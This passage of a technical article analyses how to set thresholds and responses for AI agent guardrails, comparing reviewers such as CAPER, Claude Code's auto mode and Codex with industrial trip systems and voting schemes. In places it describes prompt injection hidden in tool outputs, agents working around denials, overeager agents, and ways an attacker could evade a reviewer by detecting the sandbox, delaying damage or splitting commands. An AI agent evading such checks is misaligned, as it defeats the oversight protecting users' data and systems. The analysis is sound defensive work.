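| GPT-5.5/Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four did worse than rejecting everything. A loss of 3.74 means that GPT-5.5 accepted between 27% and 37% of the bad patches, despite the penalty. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates two faults that could produce such losses. Either the model's estimate shifts, or the model misapplies the costs to a sound estimate. The shifted estimate was the main cause here. Replacing the model's decision with code barely helped as long as the code used the shifted estimate. Using the estimate from the equal-cost prompt instead removed most of the excess loss.

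Kudum and colleagues then built a pipeline in which the reviewer estimates risk without being given any costs, a second model adds its own score, and code combines the two and applies the threshold. With equal costs, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and did better than rejecting everything, but at a cost ratio of 10:1 it accepted none.

That last result is largely due to the test's mix of patches. Half were bad by design, so accepting one at 10:1 required evidence of more than 10 to 1 that it was good, and the scores were too weak to provide it. If agents rarely propose anything hazardous, a guardrail with equally weak scores might let nearly everything through. The distortion of the estimates seems more likely to carry over to agent guardrails, though the study didn't test this. A team can easily check its own reviewer by changing only the stated penalties for errors and seeing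 whether the risk estimate changes.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

The cost rule requires an estimate of how bad each error is, and few teams could say whether losing a customer database is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as losing three minutes. The *Neyman-Pearson* approach avoids this comparison by setting a maximum for one error rate and then making the other as low as possible.

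*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies it to agent guardrails by capping the miss rate and finding the lowest false-block rate that meets the cap. With the twelve actions above, a 25% cap on misses allows a threshold as high as 0.40, which causes two false blocks. A cap of zero requires a threshold of 0.10 or lower, which causes at least four false blocks.

This is closer to what process engineers do when they meet the PFDavg target first and then reduce spurious trips. The cap can also go on false alarms instead of misses. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compares detectors for industrial plants by how much they catch within a fixed false-alarm rate. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. Capping false alarms may suit an alarm that people have to answer, but it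 doesn't limit misses, so it is a strange choice for the last barrier before an accident.

When the scores rank actions correctly, both approaches block every action whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff, and they differ only in how they choose it. A team can therefore use its cap to work out how much worse it is treating a miss than a false block. If meeting the cap requires a cutoff as low as 2, and 1 action in 10,000 is hazardous, the team is acting as if a miss were about 5,000 times as bad as a false block. If that seems absurd for local branches, the cap is too tight.

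The two rules need different information. The cost rule depends on the costs, the base rate and calibrated scores, and a mistake in any of them shifts the threshold. If hazards become ten times rarer and nobody updates the scores, the guardrail becomes about ten times too strict. Neyman-Pearson needs only a representative set of hazardous actions to measure the miss rate and a set of harmless ones to measure false blocks. It can mislead when the cap on one error looks responsible but the other error rate is too high. Ray points out that a guardrail can meet a guarantee on its miss rate by blocking everything.

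Capping one error rate can leave the other high. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) capped one error rate at 25% on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, and the other was typically well above 25%. When the two classes' scores overlap heavily, there may be no threshold that keeps both error rates within their limits, even if we know the score distributions exactly.

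Their method refers uncertain cases for further assessment. In the example with twelve actions, a guardrail could allow everything up to 0.05, block the action at 0.95 and refer the rest. It would make no errors but would refer seven of the twelve actions. The method's error limits cover only the cases that the guardrail decides itself, so the number of referrals also needs monitoring.

Whichever approach a team takes, a threshold that just meets an error limit on the test data will often exceed that limit in use. Brom compared thresholds chosen to reach a target accuracy on the cases a model decides alone. Thresholds based on the measured accuracy missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that added a statistical safety margin met it in all of them. Ray shows that scores from recorded sessions also may not predict error rates with live agents, because a block can change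 what the agent proposes next.

Moving the threshold can't reduce false blocks and missed hazards at the same time. According to Ray, no rule or combination of rules that uses the same information can beat the best available trade-off, so a team that needs fewer of both errors has to give its guardrail better evidence.

### Set points, dead bands and delays in plants

Nuclear plant engineers choose a threshold by working back from the point of damage. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites the legal requirement that automatic protection correct the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The threshold must therefore leave room for measurement error.

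For the tank, suppose the pressure must never exceed 50 bar, it rises by another 1 bar while the valve closes, and the transmitter may read up to 0.6 bar too low. The set point can then be no higher than 50 − 1 − 0.6 = 48.4 bar. If normal operation peaks at 46 bar, the set point can be anywhere in the 2.4 bar gap without causing many spurious trips. Agent guardrails rarely have such a gap, because the scores of harmless and hazardous actions overlap.

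The size of the allowance is partly a matter of judgement. The standard that NRC endorses specifies an estimate that covers random measurement error with 95% probability at 95% confidence. Instruments also drift between calibrations. NRC mentions a transmitter that may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months but stays in service for 24 months. Adding the drift from the four six-month periods gives 1%, while treating the four drifts as independent random errors gives 0.5%. The larger allowance is safer but moves the set point closer to normal operation, where spurious trips are more likely.

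Alarms that warn operators before a trip often have a *dead band*. In *OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents operating a chemical process, a high alarm starts at a level L but stops only when the reading falls below L − h. Without this gap, a reading that hovers around L would repeatedly switch the alarm on and off. A guardrail that tightens restrictions on a whole session when risk is high could also use a dead band, lifting the restrictions only after the risk falls well below the trigger.

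Another common measure is a *delay timer*, which sounds the alarm only after several readings in a row cross the threshold. In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011) calculated the effect for noisy data, using the same number of readings to start and to clear the alarm.

| Readings in a row | False and missed alarm rates (each) | Average delay, in readings |
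|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.26% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 6.37% | 2.89 |
| 5 | 1.01% | 7.66 |

Both error rates fall without any change in the threshold, and the price is time. (The price is probably higher than the table suggests. Adnan and colleagues seem to have used more widely scattered fault readings for the error rates than for the delays. With the wider scatter throughout, waiting for five readings delays the alarm by about 11.)

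Hospitals face the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed hazards when they set patient alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that delaying alarms by 14 seconds in an intensive care unit cut false alarms by 50%, and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%. For blood-oxygen alarms, a 15-second delay would remove 60% of false alarms. Lowering the alarm limit instead could let more episodes of low oxygen occur.

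A delay timer works when a hazard persists and the damage takes longer than the delay to occur. Many agent hazards don't persist. A deletion, for example, happens once, so a guardrail that waited for three suspicious deletions in a row would let the first two through. The method is better suited to risks that build up over a session. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes a version for business processes that raises an alarm only if the predicted risk stays above the threshold for several consecutive events.

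### One second in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a delay that Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause the car to make violent manoeuvres. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The person in the driver's seat could also take over during that second.

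| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 44 mph | Radar first detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | 43 mph | The software recognises an emergency, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 seconds | 41 mph | The delay ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

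The operator was the main safeguard during the delay, but the software did not warn her when the delay began. She had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds.

Factors other than the delay contributed to the death. By the time the software recognised the emergency, avoiding the collision required harder braking than its design allowed. The software was also designed to slow the car only gradually if full permitted braking couldn't prevent a crash, even though braking harder could have made the impact less severe. Full permitted braking takes about 16 mph off a car's speed every second, but a separate limit on how quickly braking could build up would have reduced the benefit here. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

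After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. That suggests the delay had done little to prevent them. But Uber had also improved the software's predictions and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and those changes may have offset any increase caused by removing the delay.

Uber's car kept moving while its software checked. An agent guardrail can usually avoid this by holding the action until the check is finished. Claude Code, for example, holds a command that stage 1 flags until stage 2 returns a verdict. A monitor that decides when to stop a running agent is closer to Uber's car, because the agent can keep acting during the check.

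## Better evidence before a decision and easier recovery after a block

While a guardrail holds an action, it can gather better evidence by checking what the action would do. A team can also make false blocks less disruptive, so that the agent loses a few seconds instead of stopping until a person answers.

### Running a command before judging it

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove the files left over from an earlier build and compile the project again, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". A project file called the Makefile determines what "clean" deletes. It might delete only the build folder, which the second half of the command recreates, or it might delete the source code and the repository's history. A reviewer that sees only the command can't distinguish these cases, so it either blocks a harmless clean-up or allows a destructive one.

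*Shall We Approve?* uses this example to introduce CAPER, a guardrail that runs each shell command before deciding whether to keep the result.

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what happens, and holds the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short effects report.
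4. A reviewing model reads the report, the command, the user's request and the conversation so far.
5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

CAPER's report lists lasting changes to files, attempted network connections, printed output and reads of protected files, such as stored passwords. In one test, a project's own script for checking dependencies read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses. CAPER reduced 165 KB of raw records to a 3.4 KB report that named the file and the failed connections, and the reviewer blocked the command. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one.

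### 102 dangerous tasks and their safe twins

The researchers started from 13 small projects in which a harmless-sounding request names a tool that also damages a file. They created 102 dangerous tasks by varying the damage (deleting or overwriting) and where the harmful code was hidden, from a readable script to a compiled program. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool, so blocking that command in a twin is always a false block.

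| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observed effects cut blocked twins from 63 to one, far too large a drop to be chance. The fall in harm, from 18 tasks to 8, is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 12% to 26% and 4% to 15%). With a weaker reviewing model, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The evidence seems to help more with removing needless caution than with catching hazards.

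CAPER blocked the harmful command in 86 of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in one harmless twin. A block therefore multiplied the odds of danger by about 86, although a ratio based on a single false block is very imprecise. Claude Code's auto mode, tested with the same reviewing model, blocked 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the twins, so its blocks did not help identify the hidden harm. When CAPER replaced auto mode's own reviewer, the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

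This test suits CAPER because all the harm is in code that doesn't appear in the command's text. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks with a wider range of hazards, the same replacement lowered harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%. In SABER's own software, harm fell from 19.7% without a reviewer to 6.7% with CAPER, but the share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. SABER has no safe twins, so the number of tasks lost to false blocks is unknown.

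The 1.0% may also slightly understate false blocks, since it counts only the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks. At most 102 of those 107 tasks were dangerous, so at least five were safe twins.

### Why predictions cut harm but not false blocks

The predicted effects came from a model that read the command and the files it refers to, following references up to three levels deep. The share of twins blocked depended on how the tool was packaged.

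| Where the tool's code was | Conversation only | With predicted effects | With observed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 65.4% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Makefile | 50.0% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Chain of scripts | 50.0% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Compiled program | 83.3% | 100% | 4.2% |

*Shall We Approve?* attributes the false blocks to uncertainty. A reviewer can block a command because of one plausible danger, such as a prediction that a script will overwrite a source file, but needs some assurance that nothing else will happen before allowing it. A prediction can't give much of that assurance. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the reviewer blocked every twin that used one.

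Unreadable code doesn't fully explain the false blocks, though. The predicting model could read the scripts, and the reviewer still blocked 46.2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer may have discounted any prediction of safety.

Trębacz and colleagues similarly report that OpenAI's code reviewer caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

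### What a trial run can't show

Restoring a snapshot undoes changes inside the container but can't unsend a message or restore data on another machine. CAPER therefore switches the network off during trial runs, which limits what they can show. If an agent tried to delete old branches on a shared server, the trial run would show a failed connection, not which branches would disappear. The researchers suggest sending traffic to a recording proxy that returns placeholder answers. The report would then include the request, but not the real server's response.

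A single trial run may also be unrepresentative, because a tool's behavior can depend on the time, chance or its surroundings. An attacker could write code that detects the sandbox, delays the damage, or splits it across several commands that each look harmless. They could also plant text that ends up in the effects report and misleads the reviewer. Neither test set contained an attacker who adapted to CAPER, so the low harm rates are weak evidence of security against one.

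An action's effects also don't show whether the user agreed to them. Misjudged consent caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own reviewer.

### Looking up the missing facts

Some useful facts are available without a trial run. Anthropic added several to the information that auto mode's reviewer receives after Apollo Research's attacks. Claude Code now looks for unsaved work that a command might discard. Before a push, it also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

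The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. According to Anthropic, on attacks it had never had access to, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic also gave the reviewer explicit rules about handling data and published no new false-block rate, so the extra facts may not account for all of the improvement.

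Other facts have to come from the organisation. By default, auto mode trusts only the working folder and the repositories already connected to it, so it blocks uploads to a company's own cloud storage. Users can describe their trusted repositories, storage and internal services in ordinary prose. Anthropic suggests starting with the company's source-control account and main internal services, because that resolves the most common false blocks. Auto mode ignores any such description in the project's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded repository could grant itself permissions.

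### What to keep from a reviewer

More information can also make a reviewer worse. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary from what the reviewer sees because the agent might wrongly argue that the user had already approved an action. It also removes tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in the files and webpages that an agent reads.

Anthropic argues that the reviewer rarely needs this material. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website and the agent tries to follow it, the reviewer can block the upload without having seen the file. But without this material, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from, such as whether an agent cancelling "job abc123" found that job in the user's queue or made up the name. There were many such cases in Ji and colleagues' test on ambiguous requests, where auto mode made many errors of both kinds.

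OpenAI's reviewer does read relevant tool outputs. A comparison with Claude's auto mode gives almost no evidence about whether a reviewer should see them, because the underlying models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks on their own. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attacks ten times each, all hidden in material the agent would read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With no guardrail, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

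CAPER's experiments offer a cleaner comparison because the researchers changed only the reviewer's input.

| Reviewer's input | Harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Command, full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the reviewer the conversation without the observed effects reduced harm but increased false blocks. Once the reviewer could see the effects, it did at least as well without the conversation. That may be specific to this test, in which no user wanted the harmful effect. In ordinary work, a reviewer that sees an agent deleting files needs the user's messages to know whether the user wanted them deleted.

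The safest additions are probably facts that trusted software collects and reports in a fixed form, such as whether a repository is public, because a yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker much less room for arguments than a page of tool output. Anthropic also lets organisations attach notes to a tool's result for the reviewer to read, which a company could use to list which jobs belong to the user. CAPER's report is riskier because it can include text from changed files, so its reviewer has instructions to treat everything in the report as evidence and never as a command.

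### Four responses to a hazardous action

A spurious trip leaves operators with a plant to restart, but an agent guardrail can usually respond in a less disruptive way.

| Response | What a false block costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deny with a reason and let the agent continue | Usually another attempt | The agent may look for a way around the block |
| Ask the user | The wait for an answer | Nobody may be there |
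| Roll back to a snapshot | Work done since the snapshot | It can't recall anything already sent elsewhere |
| End the session | The rest of the task | It may leave work half done |

The example team accepts 90 lost minutes a day, enough for 30 false blocks at three minutes each. If the agent recovered in 18 seconds, the same 90 minutes would allow 300 false blocks, or about 3% of its harmless calls. For a hazard that takes 50 hours to repair, the cost rule would then lower the blocking threshold from about 0.001 to 0.0001. Faster recovery therefore lets the team use a stricter reviewer and miss fewer hazards, provided the agent does recover.

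### Denying with a reason

Auto mode returns a denial to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Codex adds an instruction to stop and ask the user if the agent can't find a materially safer alternative.

One of CAPER's tests shows how giving the reason for a block can help an agent recover. A user asked the agent to update a database with the command "make migrate", which would also have deleted three tables. The effects report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command because it risked data loss without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the script that did the update, so the tables were kept.

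In OpenAI's snapshot of 720 reviewed actions, the agent continued safely after four of the seven denials. Trębacz and colleagues say Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They don't say how many denials were false or how much longer the work took, so it remains unclear how much a false block disrupts the work.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested how much the reason given for a denial matters, using a guardrail checked with the proof language Lean. Agents that received a bare denial often repeated the same call. When the denial explained what was missing, such as the user's confirmation, blocked calls across five models fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions for which agents then met the requirement and had the call allowed rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

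*LEANGUARD*'s 9.1% and OpenAI's "more than half" measure different things. *LEANGUARD* counts cases where the agent eventually got the original call approved, while OpenAI counts any acceptable way of continuing.

It is difficult to decide how much a guardrail should explain to an agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes feedback that tells an agent to remove personal identifiers from a draft before publishing it. Such feedback is easy to act on, but the same level of detail would help a misbehaving agent disguise its next attempt. In most sessions, auto mode gives only the name of the rule it applied, such as "Data Exfiltration".

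### When repeated denials stop the work

An agent that is denied many times may be stuck or may be trying to get around the guardrail. Auto mode turns to the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total. OpenAI says Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews.

Auto mode's limit of 20 blocks in total and Codex's limit of 10 denials in the last 50 reviews affect long sessions differently. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 reviewed calls, so a very long session in auto mode will eventually stop even if the agent does nothing wrong. Occasional false blocks would hardly ever reach Codex's limit, however long the session, because it requires a 20% denial rate. Either limit would quickly stop an agent if the reviewer misunderstood the project and blocked a third of its actions.

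A user who is present can undo a false block without loosening the rules for later actions. Codex lets the user approve a denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it. In auto mode, the user has to name what makes the action dangerous. Saying "you can force-push" doesn't clear a blocked force-push, but also naming the branch can.

In an unattended session, the agent has nobody to ask. In March 2026, auto mode ended such a session when it reached either limit. By November, Anthropic had changed auto mode to block the action but let the agent keep working. The change saves unfinished work but removes a stop that Anthropic had described as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent.

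### Half-finished work

Restarting a plant has its own hazards, and an agent that stops partway through a task can create similar ones. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's database to a new server in six steps:

1. Pause new orders.
2. Copy the data.
3. Check the copy.
4. Connect the shop to the new server.
5. Resume orders.
6. Delete the old copy.

If the reviewer wrongly blocks step 4, the shop can't take orders until somebody intervenes. That costs far more than a three-minute delay.

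Snapshots solve only part of this problem. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before each command that changes something and restores that snapshot if the command reports an error. It can clean up after a software installation that fails partway. It wouldn't help the shop, because the system discards each snapshot once its command succeeds, and the first three steps succeeded.

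*Cordon* (2026) instead treats a series of steps as one transaction. Local changes stay reversible until the end, and effects on outside systems wait until the whole series has passed its checks. This works well for an email, which can wait in a queue, but less well for the shop, because the agent can't check the copy until the data is on the new server. Once an outside effect has happened, the only remedy is compensation, such as refunding a payment.

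A rollback also has to cover everything that changed. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring files doesn't restore the programs that were running, so a program's memory may no longer match the files on disk. According to the paper, a file-system snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a virtual-machine snapshot that captures running programs takes 0.2 to 2 seconds.

Leaving the agent to decide when to undo its own work is risky. YoloFS, another system in the CAPER study, shows the agent a summary of what each command changed and lets it reverse the changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm. With CAPER, which has a separate reviewer decide before the changes become permanent, eight tasks ended in harm.

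For the shop, it would be better for a reviewer or the user to assess the whole plan before the agent pauses any orders. The plan could include a way to resume orders on the old server if something goes wrong. Users may also examine a plan more closely than a single permission request. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though this may be partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

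### When the reviewer is unavailable

A reviewing model can be overloaded, time out or return a reply that the software can't read. A guardrail that then blocks the action *fails closed*, and one that allows it *fails open*. OpenAI advises developers who build their own agents to make their guardrails fail closed.

Suppose the example team's reviewer is unavailable for 0.1% of its 10,000 calls a day. Failing closed stops about ten harmless calls a day, a third of the team's limit of 30 false blocks. Failing open lets through 0.1% of the 250 hazardous actions a year unchecked, or about one every four years. That looks acceptable if outages happen at random, but an attacker who could overload the reviewer or confuse its output could choose when it fails.

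The figure of ten also overstates the disruption from failing closed, because most outages are short and the agent can try again. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, the agent can still read, search and edit in the working folder during an outage, since those actions never go to the reviewer.

When an action is blocked without a real denial, the agent needs to know this, or it may abandon a good action. Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. When a separate safety filter refused the reviewer's request, Claude Code used to send its ordinary rejection message and count the refusal towards the limits of 3 and 20. It no longer counts these refusals, and it now tells the agent that the action hasn't been judged unsafe and to move on to other tasks, because a retry would set off the same filter.

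If Anthropic's server returns no verdict, Claude Code tells the agent whether a retry could help, and it stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the conversation is too long for the reviewer to read and Claude Code can't shorten it, Claude Code asks the user instead when the session is interactive.

Failing closed could still harm the shop if the reviewer became unavailable after the agent paused orders. The team could prepare for this with a narrow fixed rule that lets the agent resume orders on the old server without review.

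## Combining several checks by voting

A team can also have several checks judge the same action and combine their votes under an M-out-of-N (MooN) rule, which blocks the action if at least M of the N checks vote to block it. Adding a check can reduce false blocks but increase missed hazards, or the reverse, depending on M.

### Three pressure sensors on one tank

Suppose each sensor on the tank votes to trip when it reads 48 bar or more. Sensor A can fail by sticking at a normal reading and never voting to trip, or by drifting upwards and voting to trip when nothing is wrong. Sensors B and C still work.

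| Arrangement | A is stuck at a normal reading, and the pressure becomes dangerous | A reads too high, and the pressure is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 (A and B) | B trips the plant | A trips the plant needlessly |
| 2oo2 (A and B) | No trip | The plant keeps running |
| 2oo3 (A, B and C) | B and C trip the plant | The plant keeps running |

1oo2 favours safety, 2oo2 favours production, and 2oo3 tolerates one fault of either kind but needs a third sensor. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* shows how to build each one with switches in a circuit that trips when it loses power. Two switches in series make 1oo2, because opening either one cuts the power. Two in parallel make 2oo2, because current flows until both open. 2oo3 uses three parallel pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C) connected in series.

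### Formulas for plant channels

Let λ be each channel's rate of dangerous undetected failures, s its rate of safe failures, T the time between proof tests, and R the repair time. The simplified formulas assume that the channels are identical and fail randomly and independently, and that engineers test them all at the same time with a test that finds every fault. They also assume that someone notices a single false vote immediately, for example when an alarm sounds because the sensors disagree.

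A 1oo2 trip fails only if both channels are broken. At time t after a test, the chance of that is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. Squaring the single-channel average gives too low a figure, (λT)²/4, because both channels' chances of being broken rise together and peak just before the next test. A 2oo3 trip fails if both channels in any of its three pairs are broken, so its PFDavg is three times that of 1oo2.

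2oo2 trips falsely when one channel fails (2s times a year) and the other fails before the first is repaired (probability sR), so the rate is 2s²R. With three channels, the same reasoning gives 3s × 2sR, or 6s²R.

The table uses 0.02 dangerous and 0.05 safe failures a year per channel, yearly tests and a 24-hour repair (0.00274 years).

| Arrangement | PFDavg formula | PFDavg | Spurious trip formula | Spurious trips per year |
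|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.10 |
| 2oo2 | λT | 0.02 | 2s²R | 0.000014 |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²R | 0.000041 |

If these channels were the tank's whole safety function, a single channel would only just meet both limits, which are a maximum PFDavg of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05 spurious trips a year. 1oo2 would cause twice the permitted spurious trips, and 2oo2 would have twice the permitted PFDavg. Only 2oo3 would meet both limits with a margin.

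The last two spurious trip rates amount to one trip in 73,000 years and one in 24,000 years. No plant should expect spurious trips to be that rare, because one cause can make several channels fail at once. Voting also doesn't prevent a spurious trip when every sensor detects the same false demand.

### Where published formulas differ

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the same PFDavg formulas. Ye gives the same spurious trip formulas, with an extra term for shared causes. Kenexis publishes only worked figures, which fit both sets if a repair takes 72 hours. The 61508 Association lists longer PFDavg formulas from IEC 61508 that include repair time. In this example, a 24-hour repair raises the 1oo2 figure by only about 1.4%.

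Published formulas differ more for spurious trips. The refining magazine PTQ (2024) uses 2s² ÷ (3s + 2/T) for 2oo2 and 6s² ÷ (5s + 2/T) for 2oo3. With the failure rates above, these give 0.0023 and 0.0067 trips a year, more than 160 times the figures in the table. The term 2/T takes the place of the repair rate, which in effect means assuming that a false vote lasts six months on average. Replacing it with the rate for a 24-hour repair gives the same results as the table. PTQ's figures are probably more realistic for a plant with no alarm for disagreement between sensors.

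Some formulas keep only the term for shared causes, because independent failures rarely overlap. Others contain errors. Ye points out a mistake in an industry report's 2oo4 formula. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) finds that the standard's 2oo3 formula for dangerous failures per hour, a different measure from PFDavg, omits some terms and gives a figure that is too low.

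### Formulas for independent reviewers

Reviewers have no test interval or repair time, so their formulas need only two inputs. Each reviewer misses a share m of hazards and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless actions. If their errors are independent, m = 0.10 and f = 0.05 give these results:

| Rule | Miss rate | Result | False-block rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | m | 10% | f | 5% |
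| 1oo2 | m² | 1% | 1 − (1 − f)² | 9.75% |
| 2oo2 | 1 − (1 − m)² | 19% | f² | 0.25% |
| 2oo3 | 3m² − 2m³ | 2.8% | 3f² − 2f³ | 0.725% |

Under 2oo3, a hazard gets through if exactly two reviewers miss it, which has probability 3m²(1 − m), or if all three do, which has probability m³. These probabilities add up to 3m² − 2m³.

Majority voting helps reviewers much less than it helps sensors. In these examples, it cuts false blocks by a factor of about 7 and spurious trips by a factor of about 1,200. A spurious trip requires a second sensor to fail during the 24 hours when the first is under repair, whereas the reviewers all judge the same action.

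Majority voting also raises the error rate when each reviewer is wrong more than half the time. If three independent reviewers each had the 70.3% miss rate that auto mode's reviewer had in AmPermBench, their majority vote would have a miss rate of 79%.

The cost rule from the section on thresholds can help choose M. With the error rates above, a vote to block is (1 − m) ÷ f = 18 times as likely for a hazardous action as for a harmless one, and a vote to allow is m ÷ (1 − f) = 0.105 times as likely. If two reviewers disagree, their combined evidence is 18 × 0.105, or about 1.9 to 1 in favour of a hazard. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block and 1 action in 10,000 is hazardous, blocking requires evidence of about 10 to 1, so the guardrail should allow the action and 2oo2 is the right rule. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, blocking requires evidence of only about 1 to 1, so 1oo2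 is the right rule.

### A different rule for each kind of harm

None of these rules meets all the limits set by the team in the earlier example, but the team could use a different rule for each of its three groups of actions. The daily call counts are invented.

| Group | Harmless calls per day | Rule | Miss rate | Limit | False blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local and easy to undo | 9,680 | 2oo2 | 19% | 20% | 24.2 |
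| Shared but recoverable | 300 | 2oo3 | 2.8% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Irreversible | 20 | 1oo2 | 1% | 1% | 2.0 |

The total is about 28 false blocks a day, just within the limit of 30. The strictest rule adds only two of them because it applies to so few calls.

This depends on sorting the actions correctly before the vote. If the sorting puts one irreversible hazard in 20 into the local group, the miss rate for irreversible hazards becomes (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 19%) = 1.9%, nearly twice the limit.

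### Auto mode's two stages as 2oo2

Auto mode's reviewer blocks an action only if both stages vote to block, so it is a sequential two-out-of-two (2oo2) arrangement. Anthropic's published error rates for stage 1 and for the full pipeline show how often stage 2 overturns a flag.

| Actions | Flagged by stage 1 | Blocked by both stages | Share of flags that stage 2 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
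| Real overeager actions | 93.4% | 83% | 11% |
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 98.2% | 94.3% | 4% |

Stage 2 clears about 95% of the false flags, but also about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions. The 11% is imprecise because it represents only about five of the 52 actions. Both figures hold even if the two stages' errors are not independent, because they measure what stage 2 does with actions that stage 1 has already flagged.

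Running stage 2 only on flagged actions saves money without changing any decision, because under 2oo2 a vote to block from stage 2 alone would have no effect. If stage 2 cost ten times as much as stage 1, running both on every harmless call would cost 11 units per call, while running stage 2 only on flagged calls would cost an average of 1 + (0.085 × 10) = 1.85 units. Stage 2 can also reuse most of the processing from stage 1 because both read the same material, which lowers the cost further.

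The arrangement also means that improving stage 2 cannot bring the miss rate for overeager actions below stage 1's 6.6%. To recover those misses, stage 2 would have to see every action and be able to block on its own. If stage 2 decided alone, and its verdicts on flagged actions stayed the same, it would miss 10.4% of overeager actions if it caught everything stage 1 now misses, and 17% if it caught none of it. It could also wrongly block some of the 91.5% of harmless calls that stage 1 now clears.

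Voting in sequence saves fewer votes when the rule is strict. With the reviewers in the earlier table, 1oo2 needs a second vote on 95% of harmless actions, because one approval isn't enough to let an action run, while 2oo2 needs one on only 5%. Under 2oo3, the third reviewer votes only when the first two disagree, which happens on 9.5% of harmless actions.

### Averaging scores or counting votes

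A vote discards information about how far each reading is above or below the limit. Averaging the readings keeps that information, but one faulty sensor can then outweigh two good ones.

| Sensor readings | Average | Middle value | Correct decision at a 48-bar limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 and 100 bar (third sensor faulty) | 60 | 40 | Keep running |
| 50, 50 and 0 bar (third sensor faulty) | 33 | 50 | Trip |

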